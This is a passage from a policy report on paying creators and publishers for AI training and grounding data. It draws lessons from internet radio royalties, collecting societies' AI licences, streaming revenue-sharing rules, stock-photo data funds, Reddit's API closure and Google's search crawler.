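An arbitration panel proposed the first rate, using a contract between the record labels and Yahoo as its main evidence of a market price. The Librarian halved the proposed rate for internet-only stations. Mark Cuban, who had sold Broadcast.com to Yahoo and worked on the deal, then told an internet radio newsletter that he had wanted a fee per song because small stations could survive only if royalties were a share of revenue.

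Cuban had left Yahoo before the contract was final, and one negotiator's later account doesn't prove the company's motive. Still, the Yahoo contract resembles what Lemley and Noti-Victor fear in AI more closely than their own streaming example does. A large company agreed to a price in a private contract, and the government used that contract to set a price for companies that could not afford it.

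The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, took over rate-setting and announced much higher rates in March 2007. It preferred a fee per song because such a fee reflects how much music a station uses, while it is hard to tell how much of a company's revenue comes from music when the company also sells other things. The founder of Pandora, a start-up that created personalised stations, warned in 2008 that the company might have to close.

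Congress intervened again with the Webcaster Settlement Acts of 2008 and 2009. According to the Copyright Royalty Board, these acts let stations negotiate terms different from those the Board had set, and let the parties keep those terms out of evidence in later rate cases. SoundExchange could therefore give a small station a discount without Pandora using it to argue for a lower rate. AI developers have no such protection when they sign a licence, because courts can treat the licence as evidence of a market.

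### What closed Live365?

The Board announced its rates for 2016 on 16 December 2015, two weeks before the earlier agreements expired. No small commercial station had taken part in the proceeding, so nobody had argued for keeping royalties based on a share of revenue. At the new rate, the station with 100 listeners owed about $22,300 a year. If it earned $20,000, it would previously have owed 12% of that, or $2,400.

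Larger companies did better. The new rate lowered what many broadcasters paid to stream their regular programmes. Pandora's rate rose from 0.14 to 0.17 cents, according to Montgomery (2016), but Complete Music Update reports that Pandora was pleased because the record industry had asked for more.

Live365 was the best-known casualty. It had provided streaming services to small stations since 1999 and served more than 5,000 when it announced its closure, according to Hypebot's *5000+ Indie Net Broadcasters In Jeopardy As Live365 Announces January 31st Shutdown* (2016). It laid off most of its staff in December 2015 and went offline on 31 January. RBR's *Live365 is No More* (2016) reports that its founders blamed the new rates.

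The royalty rates were probably not the only reason Live365 closed. In an email reproduced by Radio World, Live365 told its broadcasters that the revenue-share plans had ended and that its long-time investors had stopped funding it. The investors may have left because of the rates, but the trade publication RAIN News called their withdrawal unexplained. By then Live365 was also competing with Pandora and Spotify for listeners. A new owner reopened it in 2017, even though small commercial stations had no revenue-share plan, so the rates did not make the business impossible for everyone.

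The new rates more plausibly explain closures among the smallest stations, whose bills could suddenly exceed their revenue. In a statement posted among reader comments at RAIN News, the online station Pulse 87 said the rates had forced it to close. Another station's owner wrote there that many stations had moved to a different host, Radionomy, though some would struggle to reach its minimum audience. Noncommercial stations could still pay $500 a year if their audiences stayed below a limit. The 5,000 stations on Live365 are therefore a poor estimate of how many closed permanently.

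### Advances and shares for record labels

Pandora could launch without asking any record label for permission, because the statutory licence for recordings covered radio-style services. Spotify lets users choose each song, so that licence does not cover it, and it needed contracts with the labels. In its 2011 contract with Sony Music, which The Verge published in 2015, Spotify promised Sony up to $42.5 million in advances over three years. Record labels also received shares in Spotify.

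An advance is a minimum payment that the service makes before it knows how much music its customers will play. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million and each of three labels asks for a $2 million advance and 5% of the company. The start-up has $4 million left to build its product, and its founders and investors own 85% of it. If its customers play only enough music to earn the labels $1 million, the labels still keep the $6 million.

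Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 technology founders and executives, recording industry figures and venture capitalists for *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). Interviewees described labels that demanded large advances and equity, which drained money from young companies and made them less attractive to investors.

Carrier's interviews show how these terms could harm a start-up, but not how many start-ups would have survived without them. People whose companies failed may blame the labels for problems that had other causes. Carrier also wrote mainly about the effects of the lawsuit that closed the file-sharing service Napster, and labels had sued one of Napster's investors too. That makes it hard to tell how much damage came from expensive licences and how much from fear of being sued.

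Labels asked for advances because a service that fails can leave them with almost nothing for the use of their music. Equity can also be easier for a start-up to give than cash. But a label that owns part of one service has a reason to give that service better terms than its competitors get.

Under the statutory licence, a commercial station had to pay only a $500 minimum for each channel before it had an audience. Small stations got into trouble later, when the fee grew with their audience rather than their income. An AI start-up could likewise get a licence cheaply and still fail because it earns too little from each use to cover the fee.

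### How much reaches small authors

The copyright scholar Martin Kretschmer reports that Britain's Performing Right Society paid £20.35 million to 15,500 writers in 1994 for performances and broadcasts of their work. About 9% of the writers received 81% of the money. The other 14,000 or so averaged about £270 each.

How royalties are divided among songwriters mostly reflects whose songs people play. A collecting society that pays according to use will give most of its money to the writers of hits, even if it treats everyone fairly. Some European societies set aside up to a tenth of their income for pensions, grants and other social or cultural purposes, which may help less successful writers. But bargaining as a group does not by itself make the payments more equal.

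Small songwriters have a stronger complaint about royalties that collecting societies and streaming services cannot match to an owner. A service can identify the recording it played but may not be able to identify who wrote the song. The song may have four writers with three publishers, or its writer may never have registered it. Large publishers employ people to register songs and correct mistakes, while a songwriter who releases her own music has to do this herself.

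Under the old American system, a streaming service that could not find a songwriter could file a notice with the Copyright Office and use the song without paying until the owner appeared in the Office's records. Services filed tens of millions of these notices. According to Tushnet, Daniel Gervais told the Berkeley panel in April 2026 that the notices had revealed a systemic breakdown. In other cases, services set royalties aside and waited for someone to claim them.

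Congress responded with the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a blanket licence for reproducing compositions in streaming and downloads. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has run it since 2021 and maintains a public database of songs and their owners. In February 2021, 20 services paid the MLC about $424 million in royalties from earlier years that they had not matched to owners, roughly three-quarters of it from Apple and Spotify. The MLC has since tried to find those owners, but a dispute over the rates for 2018 to 2022 lasted until 2023 and slowed the work.

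The MLC must hold unclaimed royalties for at least three years. It may then divide what remains among the publishers and other copyright owners it has already identified, according to their share of matched use. Suppose $10 million is left and one publisher owns the songs behind 25% of the matched streams. That publisher receives $2.5 million, even if it owned hardly any of the unmatched songs. It must pass at least half to its own songwriters, rather than to the people who wrote the unmatched songs.

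Publishers had used the same method in 2016, when Spotify settled with American music publishers over unpaid royalties and the publishers that joined the settlement were to divide the unclaimed money by market share. The method is cheap and stops the streaming service from keeping the money. It also lets a large publisher gain when the MLC fails to find a small songwriter. Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board and songwriters hold four, although the committee that recommends how to distribute unclaimed royalties has five members from each group.

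### The first AI licences from collecting societies

Some societies now offer their own AI licences, without waiting for governments to adopt the statutory licences that Peukert and others propose. Few developers are known to have signed, and prices are mostly secret.

| Licence | Price | Known customer |
|---|---|---|
| STIM (Sweden), AI music | A fee and a share of revenue, amounts not public | Songfox |
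| GEMA (Germany), generative AI | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None named by July 2026 |
| GEMA, training dataset | Not public | Klangio |
| Copyright Licensing Agency (UK), text | Not set by March 2026 | None by March 2026 |

GEMA announced the first of these in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* sets the price for generative AI providers at 30% of the net income from their model or system, including subscription fees. A start-up that earned €1 million would owe €300,000, at least 20 times what it would owe under the levy Mistral has suggested. GEMA controls compositions, not recordings, so a start-up that trained on recordings would also need the labels' permission.

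GEMA also charges a minimum fee based on how much the AI produces. A start-up that lets people make songs for free while it looks for paying customers could therefore owe money even if it had no revenue, much as small internet radio stations did after 2015. German law obliges GEMA to license anyone on reasonable terms, and a developer can challenge the price. But to use the music in the meantime, it must pay the disputed part provisionally or deposit it, which a start-up may find difficult.

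GEMA (2026) told a committee of the German parliament in February that AI providers had mostly trained on music without consent or payment. Its July victory over Suno could increase demand for its licence. The Munich court barred Suno from copying the songs in the case for training, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026). But the judgment is not final, and a separate ruling against OpenAI is under appeal (*KI-Urteil*, 2026).

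In July 2026 GEMA launched a narrower product, a dataset of around 178,000 sound files that comes with the rights to both the compositions and the recordings. The first buyer was Klangio, a company in Karlsruhe whose software turns recordings into sheet music. Supporters of licensing expect small developers to make this kind of purchase, which gives Klangio clean data and legal certainty from a single seller. But GEMA offers the dataset only for tools whose output does not compete with the works used in training, so a start-up that wanted to compete with Suno would need a different licence.

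STIM's first customer was also small. Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI songs, signed up when the licence launched in September 2025, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. STIM's Simon Gozzi told Euronews (2025) that developers would pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, with some due upfront for training. The fee depends partly on the number of works and the size of the developer's business, according to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*. This could help small developers, but we can't tell how much without the rates.

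Other terms could be expensive for a start-up. Stim's *License for AI services* requires a new licence whenever a developer retrains its model or trains it further, which a young company may do often. The developer must also use an approved service to estimate which songs influenced each output. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out that Stim's chosen technology has to be part of training, so Suno and Udio could not use the licence for models they had already trained. A new developer could build the technology in from the start, so this requirement is, unusually, easier for a newcomer to meet.

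According to Stim, STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence, while the money from generated songs goes to the works that influenced them. The first version of the licence included only writers and publishers STIM had asked individually. Since June 2026 the society has managed AI rights for its members by default, but Stim (2026) says a creator must still approve each work before any developer can license it. Requiring approval avoids collecting money for writers nobody can find, but it also loses much of the convenience of a blanket licence, because a developer gets only the songs whose creators have said yes.

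The British licence is for text and is at an earlier stage. The Copyright Licensing Agency had planned to offer AI training rights to developers of all sizes in the third quarter of 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that publishers could not begin opting in until March 2026, when the agency was in early discussions with AI companies. The plan is to put publishers' work in an online store that developers can use for training and grounding. The law firm Wiggin explains that licensing details would be worked out with developers after publishers had joined.

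Since May 2025, the Copyright Licensing Agency's new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have let employees put copyrighted material into AI prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025). The price depends on the employer's sector and number of staff. The licences do not cover training, so a growing number of customers would be weak evidence of whether developers are willing to buy training inputs.

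## How platforms divide shared revenue

Collecting societies pay mostly according to use, which they often have to estimate. Streaming services and video platforms have much better data because they record every play, but they still have to decide what to count and how much use earns a payment. Those decisions move money between large and small creators even when audience habits stay the same.

### Two ways to share a subscription

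Most music streaming services share revenue pro rata. They put the artists' part of every subscription into one pool, and an artist with 2% of all streams gets 2% of the pool. Under user-centric sharing, the service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose Ana and Ben each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes to artists. Ana plays one rapper 900 times, and Ben plays one folk singer 100 times.

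| Rule | Rapper | Folk singer |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $12.60 (90% of $14) | $1.40 (10% of $14) |
| User-centric | $7 (all of Ana's fee) | $7 (all of Ben's fee) |

Under pro-rata sharing, $5.60 of Ben's money goes to a rapper he has never played, because Ana listens so much more than he does.

User-centric sharing doesn't necessarily help small artists. In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) prefer it but cite a proof that artists earn more under pro-rata sharing if their audience consists mainly of heavy listeners. Switching to user-centric sharing could therefore move money from a little-known rapper whose fans stream all day to a famous folk singer whose fans stream less.

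Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, simulated the switch with data on 154,505 users and 890 million streams. The redistributed money would come mainly from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. The simulation is static, so it doesn't show how artists or listeners would respond. Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, tested five alternatives on 160,000 users of a leading French service and found that some worked against their stated aims. Systems with a clear principle for dividing money generally did better than those meant to favour a particular group of artists.

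Pro-rata sharing is also easier to cheat. Suppose a fake account costs $11 a month, including the subscription, and plays only the cheat's songs. Under user-centric sharing, it can earn the cheat at most the $7 it adds to the shared revenue. Under pro-rata sharing on a large service, an account that streams twice as much as the average subscriber earns about $14. The formula in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) implies that cheating in this example becomes profitable once a fake account can stream more than about 1.6 times the average without detection. Yu still defends pro-rata sharing, because good detection can make cheating unprofitable and each extra fake stream lowers the value of the others. Paying websites according to how much AI answers use them could invite similar fraud, because a site's owner could send an AI service thousands of questions that only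 that site can answer.

### Minimums on Spotify and YouTube

Spotify kept pro-rata sharing, but in April 2024 it stopped paying for recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It also requires a minimum number of different listeners, which it keeps secret to make cheating harder. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, recordings below 1,000 streams had generated 0.5% of royalties. That money now goes to eligible recordings in proportion to their streams.

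In *Spotify Responds*, Tony van Veen estimates that the rule withheld $46.9 million in 2024. He runs Disc Makers, which makes CDs for independent musicians. Spotify disputed some of his stream counts, but its own figures give a similar total, since 0.5% of a royalty pool of more than $10 billion is over $50 million.

Spotify says these recordings earned an average of three cents a month each, and that the money often never reached the artist because distributors set minimum withdrawals. A reader replied under van Veen's article that distributors combine the earnings from all of an artist's songs. At van Veen's rate of 0.33 cents per stream, a musician with 40 songs that each get 900 streams a year would lose about $119 a year, a small sum that could still cover the distributor's annual fee.

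A recording that had earned $1,000 now earns about $1,005, so the artists who gained each got very little. Most of the money probably went to music that was already popular. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) reports that 88% of the 253 million tracks on streaming services got fewer than 1,000 streams in 2025. About half of all listening went to 541,000 tracks that each had between 1 million and 50 million streams.

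Spotify also says the minimum helps defend against people who upload thousands of recordings and collect a little from each. Yu finds that a low minimum fails to deter cheats and a slightly higher one can make them buy more fake streams to reach it, which leaves every artist worse off. But Yu's model gives each artist only one track, so it doesn't test the scheme Spotify describes.

YouTube's minimum applies to the whole channel. To get a share of advertising revenue, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views in 90 days on its Shorts (brief vertical videos). From February 2027, new applicants will need twice as many hours or views. Channels already in the programme can stay, but YouTube will stop sharing Shorts revenue with those that have fewer than 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. YouTube says smaller channels will be able to earn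 bonuses instead, for example for starting trends.

Even a creator above the minimum has little say in the terms. YouTube puts 30% of the net revenue from its Premium subscription into a pool for creators, divides the pool according to what members watch, and pays out 55% of each share for long videos and 45% for Shorts. If subscribers watched only long videos, $10 of net revenue would bring creators $1.65. YouTube says the 30% reflects its operating costs and what it pays for music. A small channel has to accept these terms or go without the money, whereas News Corp could negotiate its own contract with OpenAI.

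### Paying for pictures in bulk

Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, began selling collections of images for AI training in 2021. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Made $104 Million Licensing Assets to AI Devs Last Year* (2024) lists Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among Shutterstock's customers, along with Reka, a much smaller AI company.

Shutterstock shares this income through its Contributor Fund. Shutterstock (2024) says contributors earn an average royalty of 20% on data licences, divided according to how much of their content is in the collections sold. Contributors have been able to opt out of future collections since January 2023. A 20% royalty on the $104 million Shutterstock earned from AI licensing in 2023 would be about $21 million, though the company may not have paid all of that out in the same year.

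The photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received from the fund in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a median of $0.0069 per image. A photographer with 2,112 images, the median portfolio in the survey, would have received about $15 at that rate. Kneschke multiplied the rate by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total payout of $4.24 million. The total is uncertain because the sample was small and some images may not have been in a collection that Shutterstock had sold.

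Income from data licences can also fall suddenly. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue from the Shutterstock division that includes these licences fell 47% from a year earlier, to $21.0 million. The company notes that its data revenue varies with when it delivers the licensed material (Shutterstock, 2026).

Adobe, which trains its Firefly image models on pictures from its own stock library, pays an annual bonus instead. It bases the bonus on the files it considered for training and how many licences it sold for those files over the same 12 months (Adobe, 2026). A photographer with 10,000 pictures that nobody licenses could therefore do better at Shutterstock, while one with a few best-sellers could do better at Adobe. Adobe pays the bonus at its own discretion and offers no opt-out. But it cuts the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for three months for anyone who gets a bonus, so photographers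 can collect small sums like those Spotify decided weren't worth paying.

### Markets that pay for each use

Shutterstock can list the images it sells for training, but nobody can reliably trace a chatbot's answer to particular pieces of training data. Newer markets for text therefore mostly charge for grounding, in which an AI system retrieves a text and uses it to answer a question.

TollBit and Cloudflare both began with pay per crawl, which charges a bot for each page it fetches. On TollBit, the website sets the price, and the bot can pay or leave. In July 2026 Cloudflare switched to pay per use, where a website earns money only when its content contributes to an answer. Its first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com, both far smaller than Google or OpenAI. Pachal reports that the scheme is still being tested and Cloudflare wants to let publishers accept, decline or negotiate each buyer's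 request.

Suppose a start-up answers a million questions a month and fetches ten pages for each. At one cent per page fetched, it owes $100,000. ChatGPT's answers have been found to use about 15% of the pages it fetches. If the start-up used the same share and paid one cent only for those pages, it would owe about $15,000. Publishers would have to charge nearly seven cents per page used to earn the same total, and the money would go only to sites whose pages appeared in answers.

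Publishers can also check how often their pages are crawled more easily than how often they are used in answers. They can count a bot's visits in their own records, but only the company that generates an answer can see which pages contributed to it. Under pay per use, publishers therefore have to trust the buyer or an intermediary to measure use.

Microsoft, which expanded its publisher marketplace in February 2026, promises payment for "delivered value" and lets publishers define their licensing terms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026). When Microsoft spoke to Digiday, it had not settled what counts as value and was working through several pricing models. Microsoft said the marketplace was open to AI companies that don't use its cloud service. Perplexity shares revenue with publishers whose content its AI search engine uses, according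 to The Keyword's *Microsoft launches program for publishers to license content for AI*, but how much they have received is unclear. Amazon makes its best-known payments to a publisher under a direct licence with *The New York Times*.

Small sites can join some of these markets. Pachal reports that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed TollBit's technology, far more than have direct licences. Websites of any size can adopt the Really Simple Licensing standard. But neither guarantees a buyer. eWeek's *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies* notes that TollBit and ProRata had too few users to bring publishers significant revenue.

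Publishers have trouble raising prices partly because AI companies can buy the same pages from data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which crawl the web and sell what they find. Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, so the start-up in the example could get its ten million pages for $10,000. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion, and says very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the work. The brokers give small developers a cheap way to compete with Google, which has its own index of the web, but they also make it hard for publishers to charge even one cent a page.

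AI companies could borrow the user-centric rule from music. Suppose two people subscribe to an AI service that sets aside $2 from each fee to pay its sources. One is a programmer whose answers draw on 990 pages from coding forums. The other asks a few questions about her town, and the answers draw on 10 pages from the local newspaper. The newspaper would get four cents under pro-rata sharing and $2 under user-centric sharing. A user-centric rule could therefore help local publishers whose readers depend on them but ask few questions.

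### Why paying for data can end a creator's sales

Payment for data can also change how a platform prices the original work. Luo and colleagues model one stock photography platform with two creators, basing its revenue sharing on Shutterstock's fund. Customers differ in taste, and each creator's style suits some better than others. The AI can match anyone's taste exactly, but its quality depends on training on both creators' pictures.

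The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator always gets a share of the revenue from their own sales. If the platform must also pay for data, the creators who allow training split the same share of AI revenue equally.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, scaled to 1,000 customers and converted to dollars. A perfectly matched picture is worth $40 if the weaker creator makes it, $70 if the stronger one does and $55 if the AI does. Creators get 30% of revenue.

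| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Customers' gain over what they pay | $6,209 | $281 |
| Platform's revenue after paying creators | $42,892 | $38,894 |

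Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516, and without payment for data she can cover this only by selling pictures. If she left and took her data, an AI picture would be worth only $35, and customers would have to work harder to get what they wanted. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low.

When creators are paid for training data, the weaker creator gets $7,631, half of the creators' share of AI revenue, so she stays on the platform even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of either creator's pictures from $35.10 to $62.50. At that price, nobody buys the weaker creator's pictures, and most of the stronger creator's customers switch to the AI, which earns the platform more per sale than creators' pictures did at the old price.

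Both creators gain because their share of AI revenue exceeds the sales income they lose. The platform charges customers exactly what an AI picture is worth to them, so only those who buy from creators pay less than a picture is worth to them. There are now fewer of these buyers and they pay more, so customers as a group are worse off. The total gain to everyone still rises slightly, because AI pictures fit customers' tastes better. In this example the platform earns less than before, so it would pay for data only if the law required it. If creators' costs were higher, it could prefer to pay voluntarily.

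The difference grows as the AI improves. Without payment, the platform doesn't change the price of creators' pictures, because it still needs the weaker creator to cover her costs, but with payment it keeps raising that price until neither creator sells anything.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that there is only one platform. If a competitor sold the weaker creator's pictures for $35, customers could buy them there, and the first platform would find it harder to price her out of the market. With only one platform, the model also can't show whether paying for data helps a large AI developer against a small one.

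The weaker creator must also matter enough for the platform to want to keep her. In the model, she supplies half the training pictures, whereas a photographer with 2,112 images supplies about 1/290,000 of Shutterstock's. Shutterstock would lose little if one such photographer left, so it has little reason to protect her sales even if it doesn't pay for data. Luo and colleagues add that the effect may be weaker if a platform keeps permanent rights to pictures it already has. The effect also disappears if the AI is so hard to steer that customers go back to buying from the weaker creator.

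How the platform measures each creator's contribution changes who gets the money. If it divides AI revenue by how much each creator's work improves the AI, instead of equally, the weaker creator in the example gets $5,550, and the $2,081 she loses goes to the stronger one. Prices and sales stay the same. But if the weaker creator's pictures improve the AI very little, her share may no longer cover her costs, and she could leave even though an equal split would have kept her.

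## Exclusive deals and control of access

Data owners sometimes refuse to sell to small AI developers. Jing, who doubts that rightsholders would bother to sue a start-up, worries more about exclusive licences than about lawsuits. Radsch, who wants developers to pay, fears that large technology companies will take over the marketplaces for data. Critics and defenders of payment can therefore agree that losing access may hurt a start-up more than a fee would.

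### Refusals and high prices

Foreclosure means cutting rivals off from an input they need. An owner may do this to protect its own product, as Thomson Reuters did when it refused ROSS a licence, or a developer may pay the owner not to sell to anyone else. A high price offered to everyone can also keep a start-up out, but patient investors can cover it, a regulator can lower it, and established developers have to pay it too. None of this helps a start-up when the owner has promised its data exclusively to another company.

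Exclusivity is expensive because the buyer must compensate the owner for lost sales. Suppose a newspaper could license its archive to four developers for $50 million each. A developer that wants exclusive access must pay at least $200 million, which is $150 million more than an ordinary licence. It gains only if keeping the archive from its competitors is worth more than that extra $150 million. If ten newspapers have similar archives, it would have to buy exclusive rights to all ten, at an extra cost of $1.5 billion. Exclusive deals are therefore most likely for data with no good substitute.

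A second supplier can make a refusal less damaging, even in legal research, which has few large suppliers. In June 2025 LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, agreed to supply its content to Harvey, a legal AI start-up. But Harvey was much richer than ROSS had been, and LexisNexis's parent company had invested in Harvey, so a smaller start-up might not have got the same deal.

Exclusive rights can also help competition. Lim, in *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, warns that a company with exclusive rights to a huge dataset can deny it to rivals, but adds that exclusivity can serve useful purposes, such as reducing transaction costs. A start-up might pay a hospital to label thousands of scans only if its competitors could not buy the same labels.

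### Which deals are exclusive?

García argues that leading developers are already shutting out their rivals by buying exclusive access to the best archives of human writing, which gives them a "data moat". She says text from before about 2022 is especially valuable because AI-generated writing, which can cause model collapse when models are trained on it, has since spread across the web. Start-ups lack the money for exclusive deals, and they also cannot offer publishers early use of advanced AI tools as part of the payment.

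García expects the advantage to grow when one company both makes content and distributes it. In her example, a streaming service's own films attract subscribers, the service records what they watch, and its AI partner trains on both the films and the viewing records. The resulting recommendations and translations attract more subscribers, whose viewing adds to the records. García calls this a "digital enclosure loop".

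Her article describes the deals as exclusive but quotes no contract terms, and most of the rightsholders she names have also made deals with another large AI company.

| Rightsholder | Buyer in García's article | Another AI company with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | OpenAI | Google |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Meta |
| Associated Press | OpenAI | Google |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI | Amazon |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | Google |

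Reddit is the clearest counterexample to exclusivity. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit has licensed its posts to both OpenAI and Google for hundreds of millions of dollars. Other publishers' second deals are weaker evidence because they may cover different rights. A publisher could sell training rights to only one developer and still sell grounding rights to others. The Associated Press gave OpenAI part of its text archive but gave Google a live news feed. The *New York Times* made its 2023 deal with Google mainly for distribution and subscriptions, so Amazon could still be the only developer with a licence to train on its articles.

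Record labels, too, have licensed music to competing AI companies. Warner made deals with both Suno and Udio, which sell similar song generators. In November 2025, all three major labels licensed music to Klay, a much smaller start-up.

García's conclusion could still hold even if the deals are not exclusive. Every buyer in the table is a very large company, and a start-up can't afford Reddit's price any more easily when both Google and OpenAI pay it. But based on the public record, her compulsory licence would not apply to Reddit.

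Some contracts favour one side without being fully exclusive. In December 2025 Disney agreed to a three-year deal that let users of OpenAI's video generator create clips of its characters, and Disney's chief executive said the first year would be exclusive. The licence covered what the model could generate, not training. Record labels can also limit a start-up's product. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped letting users download the songs they had made.

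A promise of equal treatment, which lawyers call a most-favoured-nation clause, can also shut out start-ups. Suppose a label charges an established developer $100 million a year and has promised that nobody will get a lower rate. A start-up offers to pay half that rate, which would bring the label $1 million. If the label accepts, it must also halve the established developer's rate and lose $50 million, so it refuses. In Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify, the clause protected the seller instead, entitling Sony to any better terms that Spotify gave another label. Most AI contracts are secret, so outsiders don't know how often they contain either kind of clause.

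### How Reddit closed its data

Until 2023, Reddit let outside programs read its posts for free through a data feed. That April, it announced that it would start charging. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told *The New York Times* that Reddit did not need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. The price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests.

The charge hit the makers of reading apps hardest. Christian Selig, the developer of the popular app Apollo, said it made about 7 billion requests a month and would cost him around $20 million a year. He closed it on 30 June 2023, and several other apps closed at about the same time. Thousands of Reddit's forums closed temporarily in protest. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities but kept the price.

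One request can return up to 100 posts, so at the listed rate an AI developer could have copied a billion posts for about $2,400. An app that fetches posts all day for its users makes far more requests than a developer that copies each post once, so it would have paid much more. A contract term, rather than the price, kept AI developers out by allowing training only with separate permission.

Researchers also lost access. Many had used Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts, to study subjects such as online extremism and mental health. Reddit cut off Pushshift's data feed in 2023 and later restored it only for forum moderators. Reddit has since set up its own access for researchers, who must follow its terms.

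In 2024 Reddit licensed its data to Google and then to OpenAI. That July, other search engines stopped showing full results from the site, as first reported in 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now*. Microsoft's Bing lost access on 1 July, according to Windows Central's *Bing blocked by Reddit, breaking search results for everyone but Google*. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform* (2024) reports that DuckDuckGo also stopped showing new posts, and that the change probably affected two smaller engines, Mojeek and Qwant.

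Many people concluded that the other engines had lost access because they had not paid. Reddit's spokesman denied this, telling The Verge that the block was unrelated to Google's deal and that some search engines were "unable or unwilling to make enforceable promises" about using Reddit posts, including for AI. Reddit also told 9to5Google that crawlers from the Internet Archive and its own research programme still worked.

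If Reddit's account is right, a search engine could have kept its access without paying by promising not to use the posts for AI. That is still a large restriction for a company that wants to compete with Google, because AI answers are now part of search. Google had bought a licence to use the posts for both search and AI, and a competitor that wanted to do the same would have had to negotiate its own.

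Reddit has also sued to protect its control over access to its posts. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for scraping its site, relying mainly on breach of its user agreement and other state-law claims instead of copyright. In October it sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data, alleging that they got its posts by scraping Google's search results. If so, a competitor can sometimes get around a block, but doing so costs money and carries legal risk.

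By 2026 Reddit was under pressure to find more buyers for its data. Its shares fell 21% on 31 July, after it announced no new data licences, and Huffman told investors that the market extended beyond Google and OpenAI. That pressure gives Reddit a reason not to grant either company exclusivity. Reddit may even let Google's licence lapse, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, because people read Reddit discussions in Google's AI answers without visiting the site.

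Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit also planned to test showing posts only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them. A wider login requirement would shut out new developers more than established ones, because Google and OpenAI have already had years of posts to train on, while a start-up would have to buy any posts it used.

### Google's search crawler

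Reddit is large enough to consider losing Google's money and perhaps some of its traffic, but most publishers are not. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), by the country's competition regulator, the CMA. Google also used the pages its crawler collects for search to produce AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its results. A newspaper that blocked the crawler to stay out of the summaries would also have disappeared from search.

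Publishers could already use a separate control, Google-Extended, to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages, but this did not keep the pages out of AI Overviews. In 2025 an executive at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, testified that the search division could still train its own AI on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training.

The French competition authority acted first, fining Google €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had used publishers' work in its chatbot without telling them. The authority also found that publishers could not opt out without affecting how their work appeared elsewhere on Google, according to *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics.

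In December 2025 the European Commission opened an EU-wide investigation into Google. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* sets out concerns that Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers and video makers, and that it may be foreclosing competition by giving itself privileged access to their work, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

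On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. Google must also attribute publishers' work with clear links, and it has nine months to make all the changes. The order does not set a price for the content, but the CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger position when they negotiate with Google because they will be able to refuse.

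Google announced its own opt-out on the same day and plans to offer it worldwide, with no effect on search rankings. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it, and that their answers could decide the case. The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups added a complaint that Google uses their members' content in features likely to replace visits to the members' sites. The groups' public statement includes no traffic figures, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). The Commission has no legal deadline and can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

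An opt-out could reduce Google's advantage over start-ups, because Google might have to buy content it now takes for free. But a newspaper that opts out alone may lose its place in the summary to a competitor. ICLE cites research finding that websites that blocked Google's AI crawler were less likely to appear in AI Overviews. Another study it cites found that only 5.2% of ChatGPT conversations led to a click on an outside link, far below Google's rate. Publishers therefore still have more reason to give free access to Google than to a new chatbot.

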